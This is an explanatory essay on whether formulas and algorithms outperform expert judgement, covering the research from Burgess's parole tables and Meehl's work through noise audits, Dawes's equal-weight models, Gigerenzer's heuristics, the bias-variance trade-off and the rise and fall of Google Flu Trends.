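# Can algorithms be trusted to outperform human judgement in high-stakes decisions? The debate since 2012

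## What is being claimed, and how did the debate start?

An algorithmic decision system is a fixed procedure that makes or recommends a decision about a case, such as whether to release a defendant before trial or grant a loan. In courts, hospitals, lending, hiring, welfare and driving, such systems now make or recommend decisions that people used to make alone. Researchers have been testing formulas against human experts since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. People still disagree about what this implies, and the debate has intensified since 2012.

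"Algorithm" can mean anything from a simple points score to a neural network. The Public Safety Assessment, a points score that American courts use to judge the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, takes nine facts about the person, gives points for each and adds them up. In a regression, a computer works out from past cases how much weight each fact should carry. The prediction comes from a weighted sum, β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ, where each x is a recorded fact and the β multiplying it is its weight. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk tools in the criminal courts, the Assessment's points seem to be regression weights that its designers rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic units. The units are connected by weights, often millions of them, which a computer adjusts until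 the outputs fit a large set of examples. "Machine learning" means fitting a rule to past data instead of having people write it.

The debate is mostly about procedures that make predictions, which not all fixed procedures do. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives the example of a tax credit that depends on whether the applicant's income is above or below a threshold. Psychologists call any explicit rule that always gives the same answer for the same recorded facts "mechanical prediction". They call it "clinical prediction" when a person combines the facts in their head, whether or not a clinic is involved. Plainer terms for the two are "formula" and "expert judgement".

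### The two positions

The case for using formulas in place of expert judgement came out of psychology. Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made it in 1954, and Daniel Kahneman later brought it to a mass audience in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Farnam Street's *Do Algorithms Beat Us at Complex Decision Making?* reprints Kahneman's list of subjects on which formulas had matched or beaten experts, including the survival of cancer patients, bank credit risks, reoffending among juveniles and the future price of Bordeaux wine. Since 2012, advocates have also claimed more broadly that machine learning on large data sets has driven recent gains in science and business, and that organisations that still trust intuition are worse off for it.

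The other side follows the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, whose work builds on that of the economist Herbert Simon. Its members argue that complex calculation works well when the world is stable and data are plentiful. When nobody can put probabilities on the future, they argue, a heuristic, meaning a simple rule that deliberately ignores some of the information, often does as well or better. Haldane and Madouros (2012), two Bank of England officials who draw on Gigerenzer's work, add in their speech *The dog and the frisbee* that simple rules depend heavily on the judgement and experience of whoever picks them. Human judgement therefore remains central on this view.

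The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Kahneman describes his fields as highly uncertain, and Gigerenzer recommends simple rules under that very condition. The formulas Kahneman admires are also often crude. One, from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, predicts whether a marriage will last by subtracting the frequency of quarrels from the frequency of lovemaking. In a running notebook, *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), the statistician Cosma Shalizi considers three ways to reconcile the two sides' findings. The experiments on clinicians may have been unnatural, the good results for heuristics may not carry over to professional work, or expert judgement may itself be a quick heuristic, about as good as an unaided brain can manage but still worse than a formula. He writes that he is "unable to judge between these."

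The debate is confusing partly because it conflates two contrasts, simple versus complex and human versus machine. A machine can run a simple rule, as the Public Safety Assessment shows. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the advantage of formulas in the older research to the consistent reuse of one procedure, rather than to simplicity. A complex nonlinear model reuses its procedure just as consistently as a weighted sum does.

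People can also follow simple rules. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to reproduce 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, using a small decision tree for each magistrate, which is a short chain of yes-or-no questions about things like age, pending cases and past revocations. The study first set aside the cases that no good tree could explain, between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's load. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the trees matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. But a rule that always answered "refuse" would also match most decisions, because the magistrates refused a personal bond (release without paying cash bail) in 82.5% of all the cases. Each magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time. The magistrates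 may well have been following simple rules that differed from one magistrate to another.

### From Burgess to the meta-analyses

The first well-known comparison of a formula with expert judgement took place in Illinois. Ernest Burgess, a Chicago sociologist, collected the records of 3,000 men paroled from three prisons and sorted them by 21 facts, including type of offence, number of associates and nationality. Schuessler (1955) explains in *Parole Prediction* that Burgess gave each man one point for every category he fell into that had a below-average rate of parole violation, then added up the points.

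In his 1928 report, Burgess compared his score with the judgements of two prison psychiatrists, who had sorted a thousand men into likely to violate parole, unlikely, or uncertain. Recht reports that the first psychiatrist was correct for 85% of the men he thought unlikely to violate and 30% of those he thought likely to, and the second for 80% and 51%. With a cutoff of ten points, Burgess's score was correct for 86% and 51%, and it classified every man. The test somewhat overstated the score's accuracy, because Burgess used the same men's records to decide how to award the points.

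In 1934 a researcher named Laune asked prisoners for their hunches about 150 men they knew. By 1950 the hunches about 110 of those men could be checked, and they were slightly less accurate than Burgess's method. Schuessler adds that neither did much better than assuming the average rate for everybody.

Meehl put Burgess's study together with a dozen others in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He argued that the statistical method would never do worse than the clinician under three conditions: the question has a small set of possible answers, such as whether a parolee will reoffend; the formula and the clinician get the same information, in a form a machine can use; and the researcher judges both by how often they are right over many cases. This thesis was narrower than its reputation. Meehl thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions and never proposed doing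 away with them, though the book's last line, "always the actuary will have the final word", made this easy to miss.

Two later reviews pooled the evidence. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. According to Recht, the formula was clearly ahead in 46% of the comparisons (by about five percentage points of accuracy or more), the two were roughly level in 48%, and the clinician was clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. In other analyses, the formula's share of clear wins ranges from 33% to 47% and the clinician's from 6% to 16%. More experience did not eliminate the clinicians' disadvantage, and they did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found similar results in 48 comparisons,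 with the statistical method ahead in 52%, the two level in 38%, and the clinician ahead in 10%.

Ties make up a large part of both tallies. A tie is a reason to use a formula if the formula is cheap, or to keep a person in charge if there are other reasons to want one.

### Why 2012

None of that research needed a modern computer. Dating the recent debate from 2012 is partly a convenience, but in that year one of Meehl's limits began to weaken, and both sides reached a large new audience.

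Earlier formulas were limited by their need for machine-readable facts. As late as 1986, Meehl observed that computers could barely recognise printed characters. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes AlexNet, a University of Toronto network of 60 million parameters trained to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Burgess had to decide which 21 facts to record about a prisoner, whereas AlexNet learned from the pixels which features mattered. After that, a formula could take an X-ray or the view from a car's camera as its input.

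*Big Data* (McAfee and Brynjolfsson, 2012), published in the October issue of the *Harvard Business Review*, applied the argument to management. Its summary reads "Data-driven decisions are better decisions", and the article criticised reliance on the "HiPPO", the highest-paid person's opinion. One of its examples was an airline that had relied on pilots' estimates of when they would land. For about one flight in ten into its main hub, the estimate was wrong by ten minutes or more. These errors almost disappeared when the airline switched to a service that compared each approaching plane with past arrivals in similar conditions.

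The article's main evidence was a study of 330 public North American companies. The third of firms in each industry that relied most on data were on average 5% more productive and 6% more profitable than their competitors. The difference remained after adjusting for labour, capital and ordinary IT spending. But executives rated their own companies, and it is hard to tell from such a survey whether firms prospered because they used data or were well run and also happened to use it. McAfee and Brynjolfsson themselves wrote that big data does not remove the need for human insight.

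Five or six weeks earlier, on 31 August, Haldane had argued the opposite in a speech to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Its title refers to a dog that catches a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros argued that bank regulators, who face a problem at least as hard, were wrong to keep adding complex rules.

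### Three questions, and how to score the answers

People on both sides often answer one question with evidence about another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish three questions, using notation in which Y is the outcome, such as whether a released defendant is rearrested. A tool predicts Y from the recorded facts, X, so its prediction is a function f(X). A judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), because it also depends on U, unrecorded information such as an expression of remorse, and on ε, noise such as fatigue or an irrelevant impression that shifts the judgement but has nothing to do with the case.

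- *Does the tool predict?* This asks how close f(X) comes to Y.
- *Does it beat an unaided person?* This compares f(X) with g(X, U, ε). Courts see what released defendants go on to do and never see what jailed ones would have done, a gap that researchers call the selective labels problem, so the comparison is harder than it looks.
- *Does giving it to a person improve decisions?* This compares the decisions a judge makes with the tool's advice to those the judge makes without it.

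A yes to one of these three questions doesn't imply a yes to the next. A tool that predicts well may still do worse than a judge who has information the tool lacks, and a tool that predicts better than every judge has no effect if the judges ignore it. The meta-analyses are almost entirely about whether formulas beat unaided people. McAfee and Brynjolfsson's survey comes closest to addressing the last question, though it may not answer any of them.

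Each question needs a way of scoring predictions, and the obvious one is misleading. Burgess's original table, which Schuessler reprints, lists how many men fell into each band of scores and what share of them violated parole. This is enough to calculate how different rules would have done on the same 1,000 men. Of these, 285 violated parole, so the base rate was 28.5%.

| Rule | Violators flagged | Non-violators flagged (false positives) | Violators cleared (false negatives) | Non-violators cleared | Accuracy |
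|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 285 | 715 | 71.5% |
| Flag men below 10 points | 202 | 195 | 83 | 520 | 72.2% |
| Flag men below 7 points | 76 | 34 | 209 | 681 | 75.7% |

Accuracy is the share of all cases a rule gets right. Flagging nobody requires no information and is 71.5% accurate. Burgess's cutoff of ten points, the one that did as well as or better than the psychiatrists, makes only seven fewer mistakes than flagging nobody. In 1949 Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan ran this kind of check on 22 published parole tables and found that, on average, the tables reduced errors by only 16% compared with making the same prediction for everyone.

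Accuracy becomes a worse measure of a predictive model as the outcome it predicts becomes rarer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate. If 50 of 1,000 arrestees will reoffend, that model is right about the other 950 but misses all 50 people it was meant to find.

Where to put the cutoff depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Moving it from ten points to seven wrongly flags 161 fewer men but clears 126 more violators. This raises accuracy, which weights both mistakes equally. A parole board might weigh them differently, and data can't settle whether it should.

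The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't require choosing a cut. It is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen violator as riskier than a randomly chosen non-violator, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Burgess's bands have an AUC of about 0.79, again on the men he built the score from. The model that never predicts trouble gets 0.5, since every pair is a tie.

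The AUC depends only on how a tool ranks the cases. Calibration measures whether the predicted risks match the actual rates, so about 20% of the people assigned a 20% risk should turn out positive. A tool can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if 50 of the 1,000 arrestees turn out positive, a tool that assigns everyone a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated but gives no useful ranking.

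When conditions change, a table's stated risks can become wrong even if its ranking still holds. In 1938 Illinois researchers produced a successor to Burgess's table from 9,000 cases. Michael Hakeem checked it against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, and found violation rates consistently lower than the table projected, by roughly 13 percent on average. Barkev Sanders had already found a worse problem among federal prisoners. Violation rates rose steadily from one score band of his table to the next for men released in the year to June 1934, but followed an erratic pattern for men released in the following six months. A change between the cases a system learned from and the cases it is now used on is now called distribution shift. To correct for it, Ohlin adjusted the Illinois table every year, using the violations of men who had just finished their first year on parole. This kept its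 predicted rates reasonably accurate, though Schuessler warned that an up-to-date table could still predict no better than the overall violation rate.

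## Why does a formula usually beat an expert?

The typical margin is small. In the median comparison, formulas are right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist. Experts do worse partly because they are inconsistent. They also combine the facts badly and let irrelevant details affect their judgement.

### What an average score rewards

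Recht derives part of the answer from the scoring alone, using an argument that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945. A forecaster reads a record for each case and gives a probability p that the case will turn out well. A scorer later compares p with the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and assigns a penalty S(p, y). The forecaster with the lowest average penalty is ranked best.

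Now sort the cases into groups with identical records. Nothing in the record separates one member of a group from another, so a rule that uses only the record has to give them all the same forecast. If a fraction q of the group succeeds, the group's average penalty is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

Among cases with the same record, the best forecast p is the one with the smallest average penalty. It depends only on the penalty rule and on q, the share of those cases in which the event happens. The overall average penalty is the group averages weighted by group size, so the best rule overall makes the best forecast for each group. An expert who works from the same record can beat that rule only by luck.

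The Brier score, a common penalty for probability forecasts, is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of success and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For a group with success rate q, it averages q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants with identical records succeed. Forecasting 0.7 for all of them gives a penalty of 0.09 for each success and 0.49 for each failure, or 0.21 on average. No one can average less than 0.21 on this group using the record alone.

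An expert who says 0.9 for half of these applicants and 0.5 for the other half, depending on her mood, is neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall, because her forecasts average 0.7. But she scores 0.25. The extra 0.04 comes from noise, and is the square of the 0.2 by which each forecast differs from 0.7. Inconsistency also leads to worse results under other scoring methods. If only correct yes-or-no predictions count, predicting success for everyone is right 70% of the time, while predicting success for a random 70% of applicants is right only 58% of the time.

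The variation in her estimates is noise only if it is unrelated to the outcomes. If the applicants she put at 0.9 succeeded 80% of the time and those she put at 0.5 succeeded 60% of the time, she would score 0.21 and match the formula. Consistency doesn't guarantee a good score either. A formula that always gave this group 0.4 would score 0.30, worse than the inconsistent expert.

### How noisy are experts?

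*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes the "noise audit", a way to measure inconsistency without knowing the right answers. Several professionals independently put a value on the same cases. For each pair of people, the auditors divide the difference between the two figures by their average, so assessments of $600 and $1,000 give an index of 50%. The team helped two financial firms run audits, with about 70 employees at one and 50 at the other, and did not tell participants that the exercise was about consistency. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the average index was 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. Among people with five or more years in the job it was 46% and 62%, so experience hardly helped.

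Kahneman later wrote a book, also called *Noise*, with Sunstein and Olivier Sibony, a specialist in decision-making. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book, underwriters at an insurance company differed by a median of 55% when pricing identical policies, and claims adjusters differed by 43% on identical claims. When the three asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book, mentions a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

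Some of this is "level noise", where one judge is consistently harsher than another. Some is "pattern noise", where people respond differently to particular cases. One person's inconsistency from day to day, which the book calls "occasion noise", can also be large. Kahneman and colleagues cite software developers whose estimates for the same task on two different days were 71% apart on average, and pathologists whose two ratings of the same biopsies had a correlation of only 0.61 (1 would be perfect agreement). *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*, in Behavioral Scientist, describes a study in which nine radiologists contradicted themselves about 20% of the time when they judged the same stomach ulcers again.

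Some of the noise in experts' judgements comes from irrelevant influences such as mood, the weather and the time since their last meal. These don't affect a formula because they aren't among its inputs. A formula can still give weight to an irrelevant input if that input happened to correlate with the outcome in the data used to build it.

A noise audit measures how much people disagree, rather than how accurate they are. If everyone in an office made the same mistake, the audit would find no noise.

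### Weighing the facts

As the number of facts in each record grows, most of Recht's groups are empty. Burgess's 21 parole factors, each scored 0 or 1, allow about two million different records, but his table covered 1,000 men, so most possible records have no past success rate to look up. A practical formula has to pool people whose records differ, usually by weighting each fact and adding up the results.

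Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that experts are good at knowing which facts to look for but bad at combining them. In a 1972 study he cites, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival.

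Combining facts is hard. One applicant to graduate school may have a score of 750 on the entrance test and a grade average of 3.3, and another 680 and 3.7. Few people on an admissions committee know how either number is distributed or how well it predicts success. People also give too much weight to weak evidence. When told that a student read fluently at age four, most guess that her university grades are about as impressive as her early reading, though the two are only weakly related.

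A regression solves this by finding the weights that best fit past outcomes. Dawes called such models "proper", and models that get their weights any other way "improper". He and Bernard Corrigan tested how much the choice of weights matters. They put every fact on a common scale and fixed its direction in advance, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour. Then they drew 10,000 sets of weights at random for each prediction problem. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in the five studies Dawes reports. The figures for judges, models of judges and random weights are averages.

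| What the studies predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
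| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights did at least as well as the average judge in every row, and equal weights did better still. Changing the weights barely changes the ranking, as long as each fact counts in the right direction. If X and Y are two unrelated facts on the same scale, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. When the facts are positively related, as test scores and grades usually are, the correlation is even higher.

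Equal weights can beat a regression because the regression estimates its weights from a limited sample, which makes them unstable. Dawes said a regression needs 15 or 20 cases for each fact. The student-grade studies had 90 students and 10 facts, and equal weights predicted better. The psychiatric study had 861 patients and 11 test scores, and there the regression was clearly better. So equal weights work well when data are scarce but can waste information in large samples. Kahneman and colleagues recommend them to companies that have no outcome data. Managers pick six to eight facts that obviously bear on the outcome, such as assets and liabilities for a loan, and count them equally.

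### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

The table's second column of figures comes from formulas built to imitate experts. A researcher runs a regression on an expert's past judgements to find the weights that best reproduce them, then uses the resulting formula in place of the expert. The researcher doesn't use the outcomes to set the weights. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg did this for 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality-test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For 26 of the 29, the model was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on.

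The usual explanation is that a model of an expert keeps the expert's general policy and drops the noise. Dawes doubted that the policy contributed much. If an expert's weights contained skill, models of experts should beat models with random weights, and in the table they mostly don't. The experts' contribution was knowing which facts matter and in which direction, and the random models were built with that knowledge too.

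Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to pick out the 30 firms in a list of 60 that would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers were right about 74% of the firms, and models of their judgements were right about 72%. Goldberg then reanalysed the data after correcting for some very skewed financial ratios, and 72% of the models beat their officers. The crudest rule, which ranked firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities, did better than both the officers and the models. It got 80% right, and only 9 of the 43 officers beat it.

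### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection. Suppose a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put his chances near zero, while the table still gives 90%. An expert can know a decisive fact like this that the table leaves out.

Meehl accepted that experts sometimes spot real exceptions to a formula. But he argued that when an expert calls a case an exception, that is a forecast like any other, so "we can check up on him actuarially". Somebody should collect the cases where the expert said "this one is different" and count how often that was correct.

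The Brier score can be used to work out how often an expert must be right for exceptions to the formula to improve accuracy. Suppose an expert becomes certain that some of the earlier applicants with a 70% success rate will fail, and lowers the forecast for them from 0.7 to 0. This reduces the squared error by 0.49 for each one who fails and increases it by 0.91 for each one who succeeds. The expert breaks even if 65% of these applicants fail, whereas only 30% would fail if the expert picked them at random. If the expert lowers the forecast only to 0.1, the break-even rate is 60%. In general, exceptions improve the score only if the success rate among them is closer to the expert's forecast than to the formula's.

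Real broken legs pass this test easily, but they also have to be common. Suppose the expert finds a decisive fact in 5 of the 100 cases and is right nine times out of ten. Each change to 0 then reduces her error by 0.35 on average, or 1.75 in total. If she is as erratic as the moody expert on the other 95 cases, noise adds 0.04 to her error on each, or 3.8 in total. She does worse than the formula even though she is very good at spotting exceptions. To beat it, she would need to find decisive facts in more than one case in ten, or leave the ordinary cases to the formula.

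Experts rarely keep the records that would show whether they do better than a formula. Dawes suggested that clinicians write down their predictions about their own patients, because people remember the times they were right to depart from the formula. He also pointed out that such exceptions can be unfair. A committee that admits someone with a low score because of a special talent turns away someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

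### Is the contest rigged?

The argument so far depends on Meehl's conditions: there are few possible outcomes, the formula and the expert have the same machine-readable facts, and both are scored on their average performance. The argument also requires the future to resemble the past, since a real forecaster must estimate each group's success rate from earlier cases.

Recht thinks these conditions decide the result. He uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that once everyone accepts a scoring rule, the best action follows mechanically. He is therefore not surprised that statistical methods win when they are judged by statistics. "The game is rigged because we organized the problem to be mechanical", he writes. A doctor or a trial judge may consider benefits that the score leaves out, and they get no credit for doing so.

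He is right that the setup favours formulas, but his proof is weaker than it may look. It concerns the best rule in hindsight, when every group's success rate is already known. A real formula estimates those rates from old cases and can get them wrong, so the proof doesn't guarantee that any actual formula will beat any actual expert. The evidence that formulas usually do is empirical. It doesn't refute the broader complaint that some decisions shouldn't take this form at all, or settle whether an average is the right standard for the person whose case is being decided.

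Recht also lists drawbacks that comparisons between formulas and experts leave out. Practitioners who defer to mechanical rules all day can lose their expertise, tire of the constant prompts or stop paying attention. Rules also become outdated. Medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades, though they become ineffective within years.

Breaking a decision into parts that people can score sometimes improves it. Dawes describes a dispute in 1974 over whether the Denver police should switch to hollow-point bullets. Both sides had been arguing for or against particular bullets, so two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve. Ballistics experts then rated bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The winning bullet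 had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it. The weights were not critical, since only eight bullets were in contention whatever the weights.

### When to trust intuition

Experts judge some things better than others. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein tried to establish when experts' intuition can be trusted. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied skilled people such as fire commanders. Both still agreed with Herbert Simon that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings up an answer stored in memory.

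Skilled intuition requires an environment with cues that reliably go with outcomes, and a person who has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, and researchers who interviewed them identified cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Long-term political forecasting does not meet the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and found them no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

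Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and he checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is reliable. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate.

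Kahneman and Klein conclude that formulas clearly outperform people in two different settings. In one, the cues are so weak that people struggle to find them and use them consistently, as when predicting which borrowers will default. In the other, the outcome is so predictable that people go wrong only when their attention lapses, as with automatic trains at airports. Most studies in the tradition Meehl started are of the first kind. The clinicians in those studies didn't miss strong, simple cues that the formula used, and Kahneman and Klein think it wrong to treat their poorer results as proof of incompetence.

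The same expert can be good at one task and poor at another. Auditors who are reliable on hard data such as accounts receivable, for example, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Klein's side of the argument stressed that building a formula also has strict requirements. The builders need the right list of facts, an outcome they can measure reliably and a body of similar past cases. The benefits have to justify the expense, and conditions must be unlikely to change enough to make the formula obsolete.

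## When does a simple rule beat a complex model?

Gerd Gigerenzer's research is largely about what to do when conditions change or data are scarce. He thinks this happens more often than most economists and computer scientists assume.

### Risk and uncertainty

Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, borrows the idea of a "small world" from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, the decision-maker knows every possible future state and every consequence of each action. Gigerenzer calls a small world with known probabilities, such as roulette, a situation of risk, and one with unknown probabilities, such as a loaded die, a situation of ambiguity. Under uncertainty, as in Savage's example of planning a picnic, nobody can list everything that might happen, so no set of probabilities can cover it. Gigerenzer adds intractability, where the problem is clear but no computer can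 find the best answer. For example, a salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 61 towns has more possible routes than there are atoms in the universe.

On this view, probability theory is the right tool for risk, and heuristics for uncertainty and intractable problems. The economist Milton Friedman thought the distinction between risk and uncertainty invalid, because we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

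Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, argue that a heuristic can be both quicker and more accurate than a method that uses more information and computation. In one of their examples, people were asked whether Detroit or Milwaukee has more inhabitants. About 60% of Americans in one sample correctly chose Detroit, compared with 80–90% of British and German people. Many of the Europeans had heard only of Detroit, so they picked the name they knew. This heuristic doesn't work for people who have heard of both cities, and it wouldn't work for anyone if a city's fame were unrelated to its size. Gigerenzer uses the term "ecological rationality" for the idea that a heuristic is rational to the extent that it fits the environment in which someone uses it.

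Gerd Gigerenzer's best-known generalisation is the stable-world principle. *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an extract in Behavioral Scientist from his 2022 book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, states it as the claim that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data. The principle combines a claim about the amount of data with a claim about whether the world changes, and the evidence for the two is different.

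### The rules themselves

Gigerenzer's group writes its heuristics as exact procedures so that a computer can test them against other methods. "Take-the-best" decides which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. It first ranks the cues by validity, which is C/(C + W), where C is the number of past pairs in which the cue pointed to the right answer and W is the number in which it pointed to the wrong one. Pairs with the same cue value don't count. The rule then compares the two schools on the most valid cue, say attendance. If one school has lower attendance, the rule picks that school and stops. If attendance is the same, it moves on to the next cue.

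Take-the-best stops at the first cue that differs, yet it often gives the same answer as a weighted sum of all the cues. Suppose the correct weights for four yes-or-no cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. A school with only the first cue against it scores 8, and a school with all the others against it scores 7, so when two schools differ on the first cue, the other cues can't reverse the result. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the three lesser cues add up to 6 and can outweigh the first, so the two methods may give different answers. In 2013 the computer scientist Özgür Şimşek looked for conditions that guarantee agreement in 51 real data sets, from biology to education. In the median data set, they held for 90% of the comparisons.

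"Tallying" counts the cues for and against and ignores their weights, which is the same idea as Dawes's equal weights. Haldane and Madouros mention a study in which counting a few warning signs would have predicted over 90% of historical avalanche accidents.

A "fast-and-frugal tree" sorts cases with a short series of questions, each of which can end the process. Gigerenzer, in *Psychological AI*, a set of lecture slides, shows a tree for spotting vulnerable banks that his group developed with economists at the Bank of England:

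1. Is the bank's core capital less than 4.1% of its total assets? If so, raise a red flag.
2. If not, is its stock market value less than 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets (assets counted more heavily the riskier they are)? If so, raise a red flag.
3. If not, are its retail loans more than 1.4 times its retail deposits? If so, raise a red flag. Otherwise, give it a green one.

A bank with capital of 4% gets a red flag even if it is healthy in other ways, whereas in a weighted sum its strengths could make up for the low capital.

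The recency rule is simpler still, and predicts that the next figure will equal the latest one. Shops use the related hiatus rule, which counts customers as lost for good if they have bought nothing for a set period. In a 2008 study, managers at an airline and a clothing firm set the period at nine months. The rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing firm's, while a standard statistical model of buying habits misclassified 27% and 25%. The two methods tied at an online CD shop.

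### Bias and variance

These results seem impossible if more information always helps. The explanation is a standard piece of statistics. Imagine collecting many different samples of past cases, fitting the same kind of model to each, and using all the fitted models to predict the same new case. The expected squared error of a prediction is then

squared bias + variance + irreducible error

Bias is the gap between the average of those predictions and the true expected value. Variance measures how far the individual predictions scatter around their average. They scatter because each model has learned chance features of its own sample along with the real pattern, which is called overfitting. The irreducible error comes from chance events that no model could foresee.

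In an invented example, a school wants to predict students' exam marks from ten facts about them. Chance alone gives marks a variance of 100, so even a perfect model typically misses by 10 marks. The school could use a crude rule that weights the ten facts equally, with the scale fixed in advance. The rule is not fitted to data, so its variance is zero, but equal weights are slightly wrong and the squared bias averages 10. Or the school could run a regression that estimates ten weights from n past students. If the true pattern is a weighted sum, the regression has no bias. If the facts also follow bell curves with known averages, its variance averages 100 × 10/(n − 11).

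| Past students | Method | Squared bias | Variance | Irreducible error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Equal weights | 10 | 0 | 100 | 110 |
| 30 | Regression | 0 | 52.6 | 100 | 152.6 |
| 30,000 | Equal weights | 10 | 0 | 100 | 110 |
| 30,000 | Regression | 0 | 0.03 | 100 | 100.03 |

The crude rule predicts much better than the regression with 30 students, the two tie at 111, and the regression predicts better with 30,000. Even then its advantage is small, with a typical error of 10.0 marks against the rule's 10.5, because most of the error is due to chance. In fields like parole or marriage, where chance plays a large part, simple and complex formulas should perform similarly whenever data are plentiful.

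The example assumes that next year's students resemble last year's. If they don't, a larger sample of past students gives a more precise estimate of a pattern that no longer holds.

### Google Flu Trends

Gigerenzer's favourite case involves both too few data points and a changing world. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a weekly figure for the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, but it arrives late. People who feel ill may search the web at once, and in 2008 Google engineers announced that they could use searches to estimate the CDC's figure with a delay of about a day. They had gone through some 50 million search terms, tested 450 million candidate formulas and chosen a weighted sum of 45 terms. They built the formula on data from 2003 to 2007, and in a test on 2007–08 its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's.

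That correlation was less reassuring than it looked because, as Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, correlation ignores constant errors. Predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, even though each prediction is 10 too low.

Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu outbreak of spring 2009 because it had learned to associate flu with winter. Google responded by increasing the number of search terms to about 160. The new version worked for a while, but its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In February 2013 *Nature* reported that the system's estimate was more than double the CDC's. Google revised the system twice more and shut it down in 2015.

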